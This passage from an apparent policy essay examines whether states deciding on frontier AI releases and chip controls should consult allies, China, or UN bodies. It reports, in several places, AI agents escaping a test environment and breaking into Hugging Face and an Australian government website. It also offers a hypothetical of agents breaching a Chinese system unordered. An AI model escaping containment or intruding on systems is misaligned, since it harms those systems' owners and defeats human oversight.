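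But the secret evidence is about the model, and other governments would still know more about its likely effects in their own countries. Secrecy can also hide a weak case. Anthropic disputed the danger in June, and outsiders had no way to check who was right. The argument also applies less to some decisions than to others. BIS published its reason for the chip licences, so other governments could have discussed it without seeing any intelligence.

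The third argument is about expertise. Kratsios told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." Few states have people who can judge what a frontier model can do, and governments without them will either guess or vote based on other interests. Most members of an open forum should therefore have no say in the result. Kratsios wants UN bodies to share best practices instead, so that states can build their own capacity.

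This argument is persuasive if the question is whether a model can help design a pathogen, which a vote cannot answer. But affected states would often raise other kinds of questions. Malaysia's trade ministry can explain what a licence requirement does to Malaysian data centres without knowing how anyone trains a model. Users can also know things that developers do not. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its co-founder Clément Delangue told the Council that the company had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Officials should hear about such experiences when they decide how tightly to restrict a model.

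### Arguments that also count against a forum that only listens

Even a forum without power over the decision could do damage if rivals take part. China and Russia belong to the G20 and hold vetoes in the Security Council. Consultation on a planned measure lets a rival learn what the deciding state fears and gives the rival time to act, which could defeat the purpose of a defensive measure. The deciding state should therefore not discuss defensive measures in advance with rivals present.

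If BIS had told the G20 in September that it planned to require licences for chips bound for Brazil from November, buyers acting for Chinese companies would have had two months to bring chips in. The discussion would have caused the diversion that the rule was meant to stop. A rival could also ask for more studies and meetings, and would gain from each week of delay.

The danger is much smaller for some other decisions. If a government plans to allow open weights, its rivals will be able to download the model anyway, so it gives away little by discussing the release first. A government that wants to impose a restriction can act at once and consult on the permanent terms afterwards. BIS came close to this when it invited comments on a chip rule that was already in force.

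Emergencies like the one officials saw in June are harder. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues for a middle course. A temporary limit on the dangerous function would contain the risk while other governments gave their views, and fewer foreign users would lose access in the meantime. Governments can also choose a forum their rivals do not belong to.

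The last argument is that a forum may become a regulator. Kratsios said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026). The reasoning is that states that regularly discuss each other's decisions will come to expect such discussions, then treat the conclusions as standards, and eventually treat any departure as a breach. The result would be a regulator that no electorate controls and whose mistakes affect every country at once. It is safest to refuse at the start, because a state that has gone along with the early steps will find the later ones harder to refuse.

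Kratsios has some grounds for concern. France's foreign minister, who chaired the September meeting, called for common rules and a global governance mechanism, so at least one participant openly wants more than discussion. The Stimson Center, in *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, notes that a Council statement took no position on AI governance but left room for members who want to monitor AI's effects on security. The administration also worries about who would write the standards. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards on facial recognition, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026).

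A voluntary international standard can later gain legal force, as happened in trade law. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, an international food-standards body, had adopted a voluntary standard on which species could be sold as sardines. In 1995 a new WTO agreement required members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these were ineffective or inappropriate. In 2002 Peru relied on the sardine standard to win a WTO case against the European Communities, whose rules were stricter.

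The standard gained its force, however, from a treaty that governments had negotiated and signed, not from discussion alone. States that want only to talk can write into a forum's mandate that its conclusions create no standards or duties. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said in 2025 that the UN's AI processes were not "top-down power grabs" and that regulation stayed with sovereign jurisdictions, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. Gill has an interest in saying so, but Washington does not have to rely on his word. It can block a text it dislikes in the Security Council, the G7 or the G20, and General Assembly resolutions would not bind it.

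A forum's conclusions are more likely to become binding through other governments, which could copy them into their own laws. American companies would have to obey those laws when operating in those markets. But governments can write such laws without a forum, as the EU did with its AI Act.

### The economic case against coordination

Economists make a case for national control that does not depend on sovereignty. They distinguish between effects that reach other countries through prices and effects that people feel directly. Suppose a cheap American model lowers the price of software abroad, so that foreign programmers lose 5 in income while their customers save 5. The programmers have a grievance, but the world as a whole would be no richer if Washington withheld the model. Damage from a cyberattack has no such matching gain. If spillovers pass only through competitive markets, no country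 can move world prices to its own advantage, and each government manages its own economy well, an international agreement can improve little.

Research on monetary and budget policy gives this case some support. Gilles Oudiz and Jeffrey Sachs estimated in 1984 that the largest economies would gain less than 1% of national income from coordination. Maurice Obstfeld and Kenneth Rogoff used a theoretical model in *Global Implications of Self-Oriented National Monetary Rules* (2002) to show that coordination may add little when each central bank already follows a good rule for its own economy.

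Coordination can do harm. Jeffrey Frankel and Katharine Rockett (1988) simulated bargaining between governments with different, and sometimes wrong, beliefs about how the world economy works. The agreed policies left the United States better off in only a little over half the cases. Governments that wrongly believe a model helps attackers more than defenders could likewise agree on a delay that makes everyone less safe.

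In *Obstacles to International Policy Coordination, and How to Overcome Them* (2013), Jonathan Ostry and Atish Ghosh of the IMF examine why coordination is so rare. One obstacle is size, since small economies' policies have little effect on a large one, which therefore has little reason to bargain with them. Governments also disagree about the state of the economy and about how one country's policies affect another, and they often overlook trade-offs among their own goals. All of these obstacles could apply to AI, especially size. But they are not reasons to do without coordination, and Ostry and Ghosh recommend a neutral assessor to narrow the disagreements and guideposts to limit harmful spillovers.

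The economic argument also applies poorly to frontier AI where the stakes are highest. The harm from theft, cyberattacks and pathogens does not come through prices. Denied access does involve markets, but not competitive ones, because a few companies make the best models and one manufactures most of the advanced chips. A state that controls such a supply can gain by restricting it while others lose more than it gains. Governments also cannot recall published weights the way central banks can correct a mistaken interest rate at a later meeting. The argument does hold for complaints about sales or wages lost because a foreign model is cheaper, and a forum could reasonably decline to hear those.

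### Whether anyone rejects notification

American officials accept some contact with other governments over AI. Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States supports international dialogue. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said in June that the White House "is highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he also said, according to Nextgov, that it was still discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cyber threats and deepfakes. Before Xi's visit in September, American and Chinese officials discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

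Neither these officials nor Russia's delegate ruled out notification itself. Other states learn from an incident notice that something has gone wrong, but an affected state also wants to know when a model is about to be released or withdrawn. Washington has not offered advance notice of this kind, and it gave little or no reported notice of its decisions in June and November.

Trump's words at APEC could be read as ruling out a duty to give notice and then wait, since waiting would restrain the deciding state. They do not obviously rule out a notice sent when a decision takes effect. Such a notice need not contain classified evidence, and it gives rivals no time to act first. Of the five arguments, only the fear of hardening still applies, and it is much weaker if the notice is voluntary.

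## The case for consulting only allies and the main rival

The Trump administration rejects global rules on AI but discusses the subject with selected allies and, separately, with China. Some people who want more consultation than Washington now offers also prefer small groups. They think a state making these decisions should talk to the few governments whose actions can change the outcome, or to those it can trust with secrets.

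These tests lead to different choices of government. China's conduct matters a great deal because it builds frontier models, but American officials would be very unlikely to show it how to get around an American model's safeguards. They might show New Zealand, whose own decisions about AI have little effect abroad. The argument therefore has two versions, one for consulting allies and one for consulting the main rival.

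### Why small groups agree more easily

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group can often provide something that benefits all its members when a large group cannot. In a small group, one member's share of the benefit may exceed the whole cost, so that member has a reason to pay even if nobody else does. Likewise, in the earlier numerical example, a deal between the deciding state and two others would have reduced the harm to all five affected states.

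Bargaining also gets harder with each state that has to consent. If each state has a 98% chance of accepting a text, whatever the others do, seven states will all accept it about 87% of the time, but 193 states only about 2% of the time. The same figures apply to keeping a secret if each government that holds it has a 2% chance of leaking it. Real governments often follow a neighbour or a bloc, so agreement among 193 is more likely than this calculation implies, and open forums can vote instead of waiting for consensus. Voting doesn't prevent leaks, though, so the argument from confidentiality is stronger than the one from the difficulty of bargaining.

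A small group can also grow. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, began in 1975 with seven states, including the Soviet Union, and now has 48. The founders of such a group write the rules, and later members accept them or stay out. This avoids renegotiating the rules, but later members may not regard them as their own.

Nothing in the theory protects outsiders. In the earlier example of a ban on all foreign users, five other states each lost 2. If the deciding state exempts its two closest allies, the total loss abroad falls from 10 to 6. But the three states still under the ban are no better off, and the two governments that the deciding state is most likely to listen to no longer have a reason to complain.

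### Access for trusted partners

The most modest allied proposal would exempt allies from restrictions aimed at others. The June order on Anthropic's models did not distinguish allies from other countries. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* reports that French President Emmanuel Macron called for wider access to Mythos, saying Europe needed such tools for cyber defence and to protect critical infrastructure. The magazine describes "trusted partners" as a compromise in which particular states or companies get access if they accept American conditions on use and oversight.

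The argument for consulting only allies and the main rival is that it reduces denied access while adding little exported risk. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for graded access. A developer could vet experts, give them versions of a model with fewer safeguards and control the environment in which they work. Total bans also harm the country that imposes them, because allies start looking for other suppliers.

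But whoever grants access can also take it away. Al Majalla argues that the compromise would divide the West into tiers, with broad access for one ally, limited access for another and none for a third. A government that relied on American permission to protect its power grid would hesitate to quarrel with Washington about tariffs. Access would then become a reward for political alignment, even if nobody intended it.

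Published criteria would reduce this danger. RUSI asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse there is for those placed in a lower tier. It contrasts the classified threshold in the American executive order with the EU's AI Office, whose powers to demand information and evaluate models are set out in a published law. A foreign bank judged on how well it could protect a model from theft could qualify regardless of its government's views on American trade policy. Some criteria would have to stay secret, but others could be published.

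States left outside also have alternatives, which limits what exclusion can achieve. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. RUSI doubts that such projects can bring full independence. But Washington can no longer limit the access of customers who move to downloaded Chinese models, so an overly narrow access policy eventually weakens American control.

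### Amodei's coalition and Belfield's joint programme

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants democracies to coordinate the rules themselves. His June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes independent tests for models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and would let governments block or reverse the release of models that fail. Internationally, according to Ryan (2026) in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, the plan would have democracies coordinate their regulation, share advanced chips with trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access, with universal participation as a longer-term hope. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in restricting adversaries' access to chips.

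If every member applied the same tests to its own models too, the plan would satisfy Ruggie's definition of multilateral action.

Ryan supports stronger public control of frontier AI but objects to the coalition's closed membership. A pathogen designed with AI's help would threaten people whether or not their government belonged to the coalition. Inspectors would need access to the places where the risks are, including rival countries. States are also more likely to comply with rules they helped to write. Amodei's essay mentions developing countries, many of which have weak cyber defences and little spare hospital capacity, only once, as possible recipients of benefits. Ryan points out that besides alliances, the nuclear age produced the Non-Proliferation Treaty and international inspections, which were meant for rivals as well as friends.

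Ryan also raises a difficulty with seeking agreement among all states. In 2001, negotiations on a system for verifying the ban on biological weapons collapsed after a decade of work, when the United States rejected the draft. Ryan concludes that governments should start work on verification early. But a decade is many times longer than the interval between frontier models, and states that waited for a universal system would have no common tests in the meantime. This is a good reason to begin with a coalition. To answer the complaint about legitimacy, though, the coalition would have to let other states help write the rules before they are settled.

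In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024), a researcher at Cambridge, suggests an even closer arrangement in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together. Belfield assumes that the largest models will keep needing much more compute, so that by 2030 a single cluster could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Allies could share the cost and provide things the project would need, such as Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories, British and Canadian researchers, and French or Scandinavian electricity.

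Belfield considers having the members decide by consensus, by one vote per state, or by votes weighted by contribution. All three could lead to deadlock or let the other members outvote the United States. Belfield therefore expects the United States to make the decisions after notifying and consulting its partners, who would have no formal power over the result.

The partners' ability to leave would make Washington listen. They could take their money and chip supplies to a joint project of their own, and even if that project lagged behind, the American one would lose time to China. Belfield admits that the threat is only partly credible, because the East Asian allies depend on American protection against China. Still, by this argument, the Netherlands and Taiwan can expect a real hearing because they control steps in chip production that Washington cannot easily replace, while most affected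 states control nothing comparable.

The Second World War's Manhattan Project shows the risks of such a partnership for both sides. Klaus Fuchs, one of the most damaging Soviet spies in the project, was a British citizen, so even close allies can be a source of leaks. Belfield would partly address this risk by keeping the computers in the United States under American security. Britain and Canada handed over research and scientists but had no share in the decisions and no access to the bomb after the war. Allies can avoid the same outcome by settling the terms before they join.

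Belfield ranks the allied project, a private one and a purely national one on seven properties. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are judgements, and the legitimacy ranking compares the allied project only with two narrower ones, not with a body open to all states.

### What the allied groups have agreed

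The Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership between Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, is the group with the longest habit of sharing secrets. In June the heads of its cybersecurity agencies warned in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift* that frontier models would transform attack and defence within months.

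The five countries' home affairs and security ministers met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. According to their communiqué, *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2026), they discussed which "characteristics of an artificial intelligence model" may need additional government scrutiny. This comes close to discussing the standard for a release decision, a subject that a small group that shares intelligence should handle well. The communiqué does not list the characteristics, so other governments and developers cannot use them.

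The ministers also promised to work with industry on "enabling timely access to frontier models". But British and Australian users lost access in June because of an order from Washington, and the communiqué does not commit any of the five governments to warn the others before issuing such an order.

Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, has more members and covers less sensitive matters. It started in December 2025 with a handful of countries. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan after its June summit. Bean defends the initiative but cites critics who call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and who point out that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

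On 15 November 2026 ten of its participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. VOA (2026), the American state broadcaster, lists them as the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands signed, although both are crucial to making advanced chips.

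The signatories agreed on which sensitive technologies and infrastructure need protection. Sensitive technology includes goods, software, materials and knowledge, and the infrastructure ranges from ports to power and computer networks. They said that they would work together to stop theft and smuggling of AI technology, and they called for coordinated action against economic coercion. They also resolved to set up five working groups, which The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* lists:

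- policies that favour innovation
- adoption of AI in key sectors
- cooperation along the supply chain
- "safe harbours" and supply-chain security hubs
- security and resilience

As reported, none of these commitments requires a signatory to consult the others before restricting a model or chips. The promise to stop smuggling mostly helps the United States enforce its export controls. The partners have therefore agreed to help enforce the rules without getting a say in them. The working group on security and resilience could become a place for consultation, but its title alone doesn't show that governments intend this.

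### Members without warning

Membership guarantees little, as Singapore found when it signed the declaration on a Sunday and BIS named it in the new chip rule the next day. On 20 November, Trump said that his government would not let American companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If that became policy, it would hurt every signatory that hopes to host such centres.

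Allies had no reported warning of the June order either, and according to RUSI the leaders at Evian did not discuss the directive itself.

Supporters of small groups can reply that none of these bodies ever promised advance notice, so no promise was broken. The members could easily add such a promise. The Five Eyes governments have already discussed which features of a model deserve scrutiny, and they could agree that any member planning to act on one of those features will tell the other four first. They already share far more sensitive secrets, so confidentiality would be a poor excuse for refusing. But supporters who reply this way concede that trust and small numbers are not enough to produce consultation, and that the deciding state must also commit to it.

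Beijing objects to the groups for a different reason. VOA reports that when reporters asked about the San Francisco Declaration, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groupings. The State Department had said that Pax Silica was meant to reduce dependence on suppliers who could exert pressure, not to isolate any country. That is hard to reconcile with remarks at the Hudson Institute by the initiative's founder, Jacob Helberg, who called it part of a race that America must win and accused "our opponents" of using supply chains for political coercion.

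The charge of ideology is less convincing. The signatories include two monarchies, Qatar and the Emirates, and share an alignment with Washington more than a democratic system. That weakens China's wording but strengthens the complaint that access is a reward for alignment. China is also interested in a private channel with the United States, which suggests that it objects to exclusive groups mainly when it is left out. Governments that belong to neither arrangement can object more consistently.

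### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The argument for consulting the main rival is that the United States and China are the leading builders of AI models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). If those two countries handle an incident badly, allied agreements will not contain the damage.

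Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. After Xi's visit to Washington later that week, both governments announced a "communication channel for AI incidents" and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which was to meet next in November. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China used the ordinary term.

The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites a hypothetical case from the researcher Christopher LaRoche in which such a channel could help. An American company's AI agents break into a sensitive Chinese system without anyone having ordered it. Beijing might take this for a deliberate attack, and LaRoche finds it unclear how Washington could currently reassure it. A message through an agreed channel might prevent retaliation. Because the incident would already have happened,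 the message would also give a rival less chance to exploit the information than advance notice of an export control would.

The benefit depends on details that the governments have not published. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asks whether an "incident" includes a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who will answer at each end. If the two sides define "incident" differently, one may wait for a warning that the other does not think it has to give.

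### What Shenzhen added

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. Bessent said in a television interview the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that no major military operation should start without a person taking part (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Xi and President Joe Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described extends human involvement to other major operations, though he did not define "major". The Chinese account of the meeting referred more generally to keeping AI under human control.

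On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails, the two of us", KJZZ reports. He gave no details of their content or timing. The announcement appears to conflict with his statement at APEC a day earlier that he opposed anything that could restrain the technology, unless he objects only to restraints that countries besides the US and China help to write.

None of this amounts to consultation on whether to release a model. Before the summit, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release, which would be the closest thing to such consultation. Sharing test methods is easier than sharing results, and it would let each government judge its own models in a way the other understood. It is unclear from reports of the meeting whether the exchange took place.

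The channel does not appear to be working yet. Days before the summit, VOA reported, citing Reuters, that the emergency mechanism was not operational and that communication relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. After the summit, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement in principle to "explore" a notification mechanism, which is weaker than the September promise to establish one. The mechanism's scope and operation remained unclear.

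Chip controls have been outside the talks from the start (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). BIS released its November rule three days before the leaders met, and Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. The channel could help with exported risk, but China cannot use it to contest denied access, its main complaint about American decisions.

### A substitute for a forum or a first step

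The channel could make a multilateral forum seem unnecessary. If the two governments whose companies build nearly all frontier models warned each other of incidents, used similar tests and restrained their own developers, they would deal with much of the risk those models pose to other countries, without waiting for 191 other governments. Trump's phrase "the two of us" fits this view, as does his administration's hostility to global bodies. Supporters of this view can add that third countries would gain most from a lower risk of conflict between the two powers, even if they had no part in the talks.

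Others see the channel as a beginning. LaRoche calls a hotline "a step in the right direction". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future, so modest contacts may be all that is available for now. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing says summits become valuable when they build enough institutional capacity to settle disputes without the two presidents. Once officials have agreed on what counts as an incident and tested a way to report it, they could offer the same form of notice to other governments. Belfield likewise leaves agreements with adversaries to the last stage of the allied programme. By then, the programme would produce test results that members could share in redacted form.

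Events so far favour treating a channel between Washington and Beijing as a first step. The best-known case of an AI agent entering a foreign government's system happened in Australia, which would have received no notice through that channel. Australia at least has the Five Eyes, but Kenya or Brazil would have had neither route. The two powers also have no reason to discuss how their access rules affect third countries, and they might even settle a dispute at those countries' expense, for example by trading chip licences for restraint on open weights. Private talks with allies and with rivals can each deal with part of the problem, but states in neither group would still depend on others to raise their interests.

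## The case for bringing them before bodies open to all states

Supporters of bodies open to all states argue that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Kenya, for example, is outside both the Five Eyes and the talks between Washington and Beijing, but it has a vote in the UN General Assembly. Supporters also argue that AI's risks cross every border, so rules written by a few countries will fail when the rest ignore them.

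### Who counts as affected

Philosophers call the moral claim the all-affected principle. Robert Goodin defends it in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), which asks who should belong to the group that makes a democratic decision. Voters cannot settle this by voting, because someone would first have to decide who may vote on it. Goodin argues that people should have a say together because their interests are linked, and that shared territory or nationality matters only as a rough sign of this. On this view, a Kenyan has a claim to be heard on the release of an American model that can break into her hospital's software.

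The main difficulty is that who is affected depends on what is decided. Suppose the United States considers offering Kenyan hospitals a model that finds flaws in their software. If it makes the offer, Kenya is affected and should have been heard. If it decides against the offer, nothing changes in Kenya, so on a narrow reading of "affected" Kenya had no claim to be heard. Nobody could tell whether to invite Kenya until the United States had decided, and the United States could avoid its duty to hear Kenya by deciding against the offer or never considering it.

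Goodin replies that the group should include everyone who might be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. Kenya then has a claim either way. Goodin accepts that, in principle, the group would include nearly everyone in the world on nearly every question. Critics see this as a reason to drop the principle. Including everyone is less strange for frontier models than for a town's parking rules, because a developer can usually publish a model's weights, and people in any country could then download them.

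Other philosophers make the principle less demanding. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people should have power in proportion to their stake in a decision. David Owen has argued that affected outsiders are owed consideration of their interests and a place to contest the decision, which is less than a vote and close to consultation.

Being affected by a decision does not always give someone a right to a say in it. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), imagines four men who propose to the same woman. Her answer will change all their lives, but none of them has a right to vote on it. A French developer that loses customers to a better American model is in much the same position, but a French hospital that criminals attack with the model has a stronger claim to a say.

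Governments could avoid arguing about each case by agreeing in advance which kinds of decision call for a hearing and which states should be heard. They might hear every state before a developer publishes the weights of a frontier model, but only the excluded states when a government restricts exports. Because they would settle this list before anyone knew the outcome of a particular case, a state could not avoid the duty to hear others by what it decided. Goodin's wide group makes sense for writing the list, since any state might one day be affected by another state's decision. The principle therefore supports a universal body more strongly for agreeing a procedure than for judging each model.

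The principle also concerns people, but the UN's members are governments. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, has the same vote in the General Assembly as India, with more than 1.4 billion, and some governments do not let their people choose them. A hearing before 193 governments therefore only approximates a hearing for everyone affected, though it comes closer than one before five governments.

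### Whether the risks require every state

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council in September that it faced a threat "that none can contain alone", according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. One country plainly cannot contain such a threat by itself, but whether all 193 UN member states are needed depends on the risk.

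An agreement between two countries might be enough for now to govern the building of new models. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. If both governments restrained their developers, the other 191 UN members could do little to undermine the agreement.

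Someone with a downloaded model can misuse it from any country. If they were using it to design a pathogen, the local police would have to find them, and if the police failed, a local hospital would see the first patients. Other countries' safety can therefore depend heavily on a government with no AI industry. That government will cooperate more readily if it knows what to look for and helped decide what that should be.

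The claim that countries ignore rules they did not help to write is weaker. Data centres in Thailand will probably obey the American chip rule of November 2026, whatever they think of it, because they want more American chips. A state that controls a scarce product can often get others to follow rules they never agreed to. But no government has that leverage over people who have already downloaded a model, so the claim is much stronger for open weights than for chips.

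### What speakers asked of the Security Council

On 23 September 2026 the Security Council heard from Bengio, three company chiefs, and ministers and ambassadors. Although the Council is not open to all states, any UN member can bring a dangerous situation to its attention. It had discussed AI several times since 2023, most recently in an informal dialogue on 2 September, which the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) describes. According to the centre's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the 23 September briefing was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control.

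France held the Council's presidency that month and called the meeting. It first had to show that AI was a matter of international peace and security, so it argued that AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. An unnamed European diplomat gave The Straits Times another reason, that algorithms reacting to each other might one day start a war.

Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the four invited speakers wanted. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wanted a single set of global standards. Hürriyet Daily News summarises the French and Chinese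 requests.

| Speaker | What they asked for |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, UN scientific panel | A common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them; agreements to promote AI that is safe by design; licensing |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; fast incident reporting; secure channels for sharing newly found vulnerabilities and threats |
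| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; ways for states to assess models and verify promises; common tests; notification of serious incidents |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents, including mandatory sharing of complete records of what AI agents did; more use of open-source AI |
| France | An international framework to regulate AI |
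| Britain | A single set of global safety standards, which it will pursue as G20 president in 2027 |
| China | Stronger regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders |

The speakers in these accounts asked for general standards or for reports of things that had already gone wrong. None proposed that the Council or any other body examine a particular national decision. An incident-reporting system would have told Australia about the OpenAI agent that entered its government website, but it would not have warned Australians that Washington was about to cut off Fable 5, because an export order is not an incident.

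Three of the requests could affect individual releases. If states could assess frontier models for themselves, as Amodei proposed, they might do so before a release and object to what they found. A licence covers one model or developer, but other countries gain no say if national regulators issue it. Altman's secure channels would probably help affected states most in a case like Mythos Preview, because banks and hospitals abroad could learn of flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model.

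Altman also told the Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions, and that governments "accountable to the people they serve" should shape them. The all-affected principle requires more than this, because the American government is not accountable to Kenyans. The executives also had their own interests, since common standards would spare OpenAI and Anthropic a different test in each market, and Delangue's company hosts open models.

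Britain chose the G20 as the venue for a single set of global standards, but most UN members have no seat of their own there, so a minority of states would draft them. Those states could then send the standards to the General Assembly for approval, but the other members would be accepting or rejecting a text they had not helped write.

The meeting apparently produced no resolution or agreed statement, since press accounts mention neither. It was a briefing, in which the Council hears speakers and need not decide anything. Because the United States opposed new global governance structures, a binding resolution had no chance.

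### What the veto can and cannot stop

As permanent members of the UN Security Council, the United States and China can each veto a resolution about their own decisions, so the Council cannot force either to change them. But the veto does not apply to procedural questions, such as whether to put a subject on the agenda. Nine of the 15 members can therefore have a decision discussed over the objection of the state that made it. The Council has previously discussed a single country's project, Ethiopia's dam on the Nile.

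The UN Charter also has a provision close to Owen's version of the all-affected principle. Under Article 31, a state outside the Security Council may join a discussion, without a vote, when the Council considers that state's interests "specially affected". If the Council had met in June to discuss the loss of Fable 5, Japan or Kenya could have used this provision to describe how the loss was affecting its companies. Since 2022, the General Assembly has also held a debate within ten working days of any veto by a permanent member, at which the member that cast it can explain its decision.

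These procedures can produce a hearing and some pressure to give reasons, but not a quick remedy. The Stimson Center objects that the Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945 and that many UN procedures date from the age of telegrams. Most members would hesitate to use their influence with Washington or Beijing over a software firm's lost access. The Council is much better suited to dealing with a release that threatens many countries with serious harm than with a trade grievance.

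### The Scientific Panel

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly. In August 2025 the Assembly set up two bodies for AI through a resolution it adopted without a vote, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all the UN's regions. Its task is to assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", according to the digital-policy project CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). It can also publish thematic briefs between reports.

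It presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026. The report describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may get clear evidence too late. It estimates that the length of the software tasks AI agents can do doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become roughly three to eight times as long between annual reports.

The panel is the UN's best answer to the complaint that few governments understand frontier AI. A health ministry that cannot test a model can read 40 specialists' assessment of the research. But the panel depends on what others publish. In September it issued a brief on the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Plenty of material on that attack was public, including a timeline in which Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents, as Stanciuc reports. But outsiders had almost no information on the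 weakness that led to the June order.

The brief is the closest the panel has come to examining a particular case, and it concerned a company's accident rather than a government's decision. Nothing in the mandate, as CADE describes it, authorises the panel to judge whether a state was right to release or restrict a model. The panel could summarise research on what happens when a government allows only domestic firms access, and affected states could quote that summary in their complaints. But there would be little research on a decision made last week.

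Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because doing so would politicise the panel's evidence. Bengio's call for licensing at the Security Council is in tension with that restraint. A scientist may hold opinions, but this call gives governments that dislike licensing an excuse to treat the next report as advocacy.

### The Global Dialogue

The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The UN General Assembly decided it should meet once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its subjects include human oversight of AI and the development of open AI models, so it can discuss open weights in general terms.

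The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN members could attend, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). More than 60 ministers came. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

The outcome was a summary by the two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. It records the discussion and the points on which views were converging, but does not bind any government. The main themes CADE lists are unequal access to AI, capacity and infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children, and cooperation. The list does not include any particular state's decision, although the American controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had ended only six days before the session opened.

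A delegate could presumably mention such a decision in a speech, but nobody would have to reply. The resolution's provisions on the Dialogue's format and subjects set up a general discussion and no procedure for complaints.

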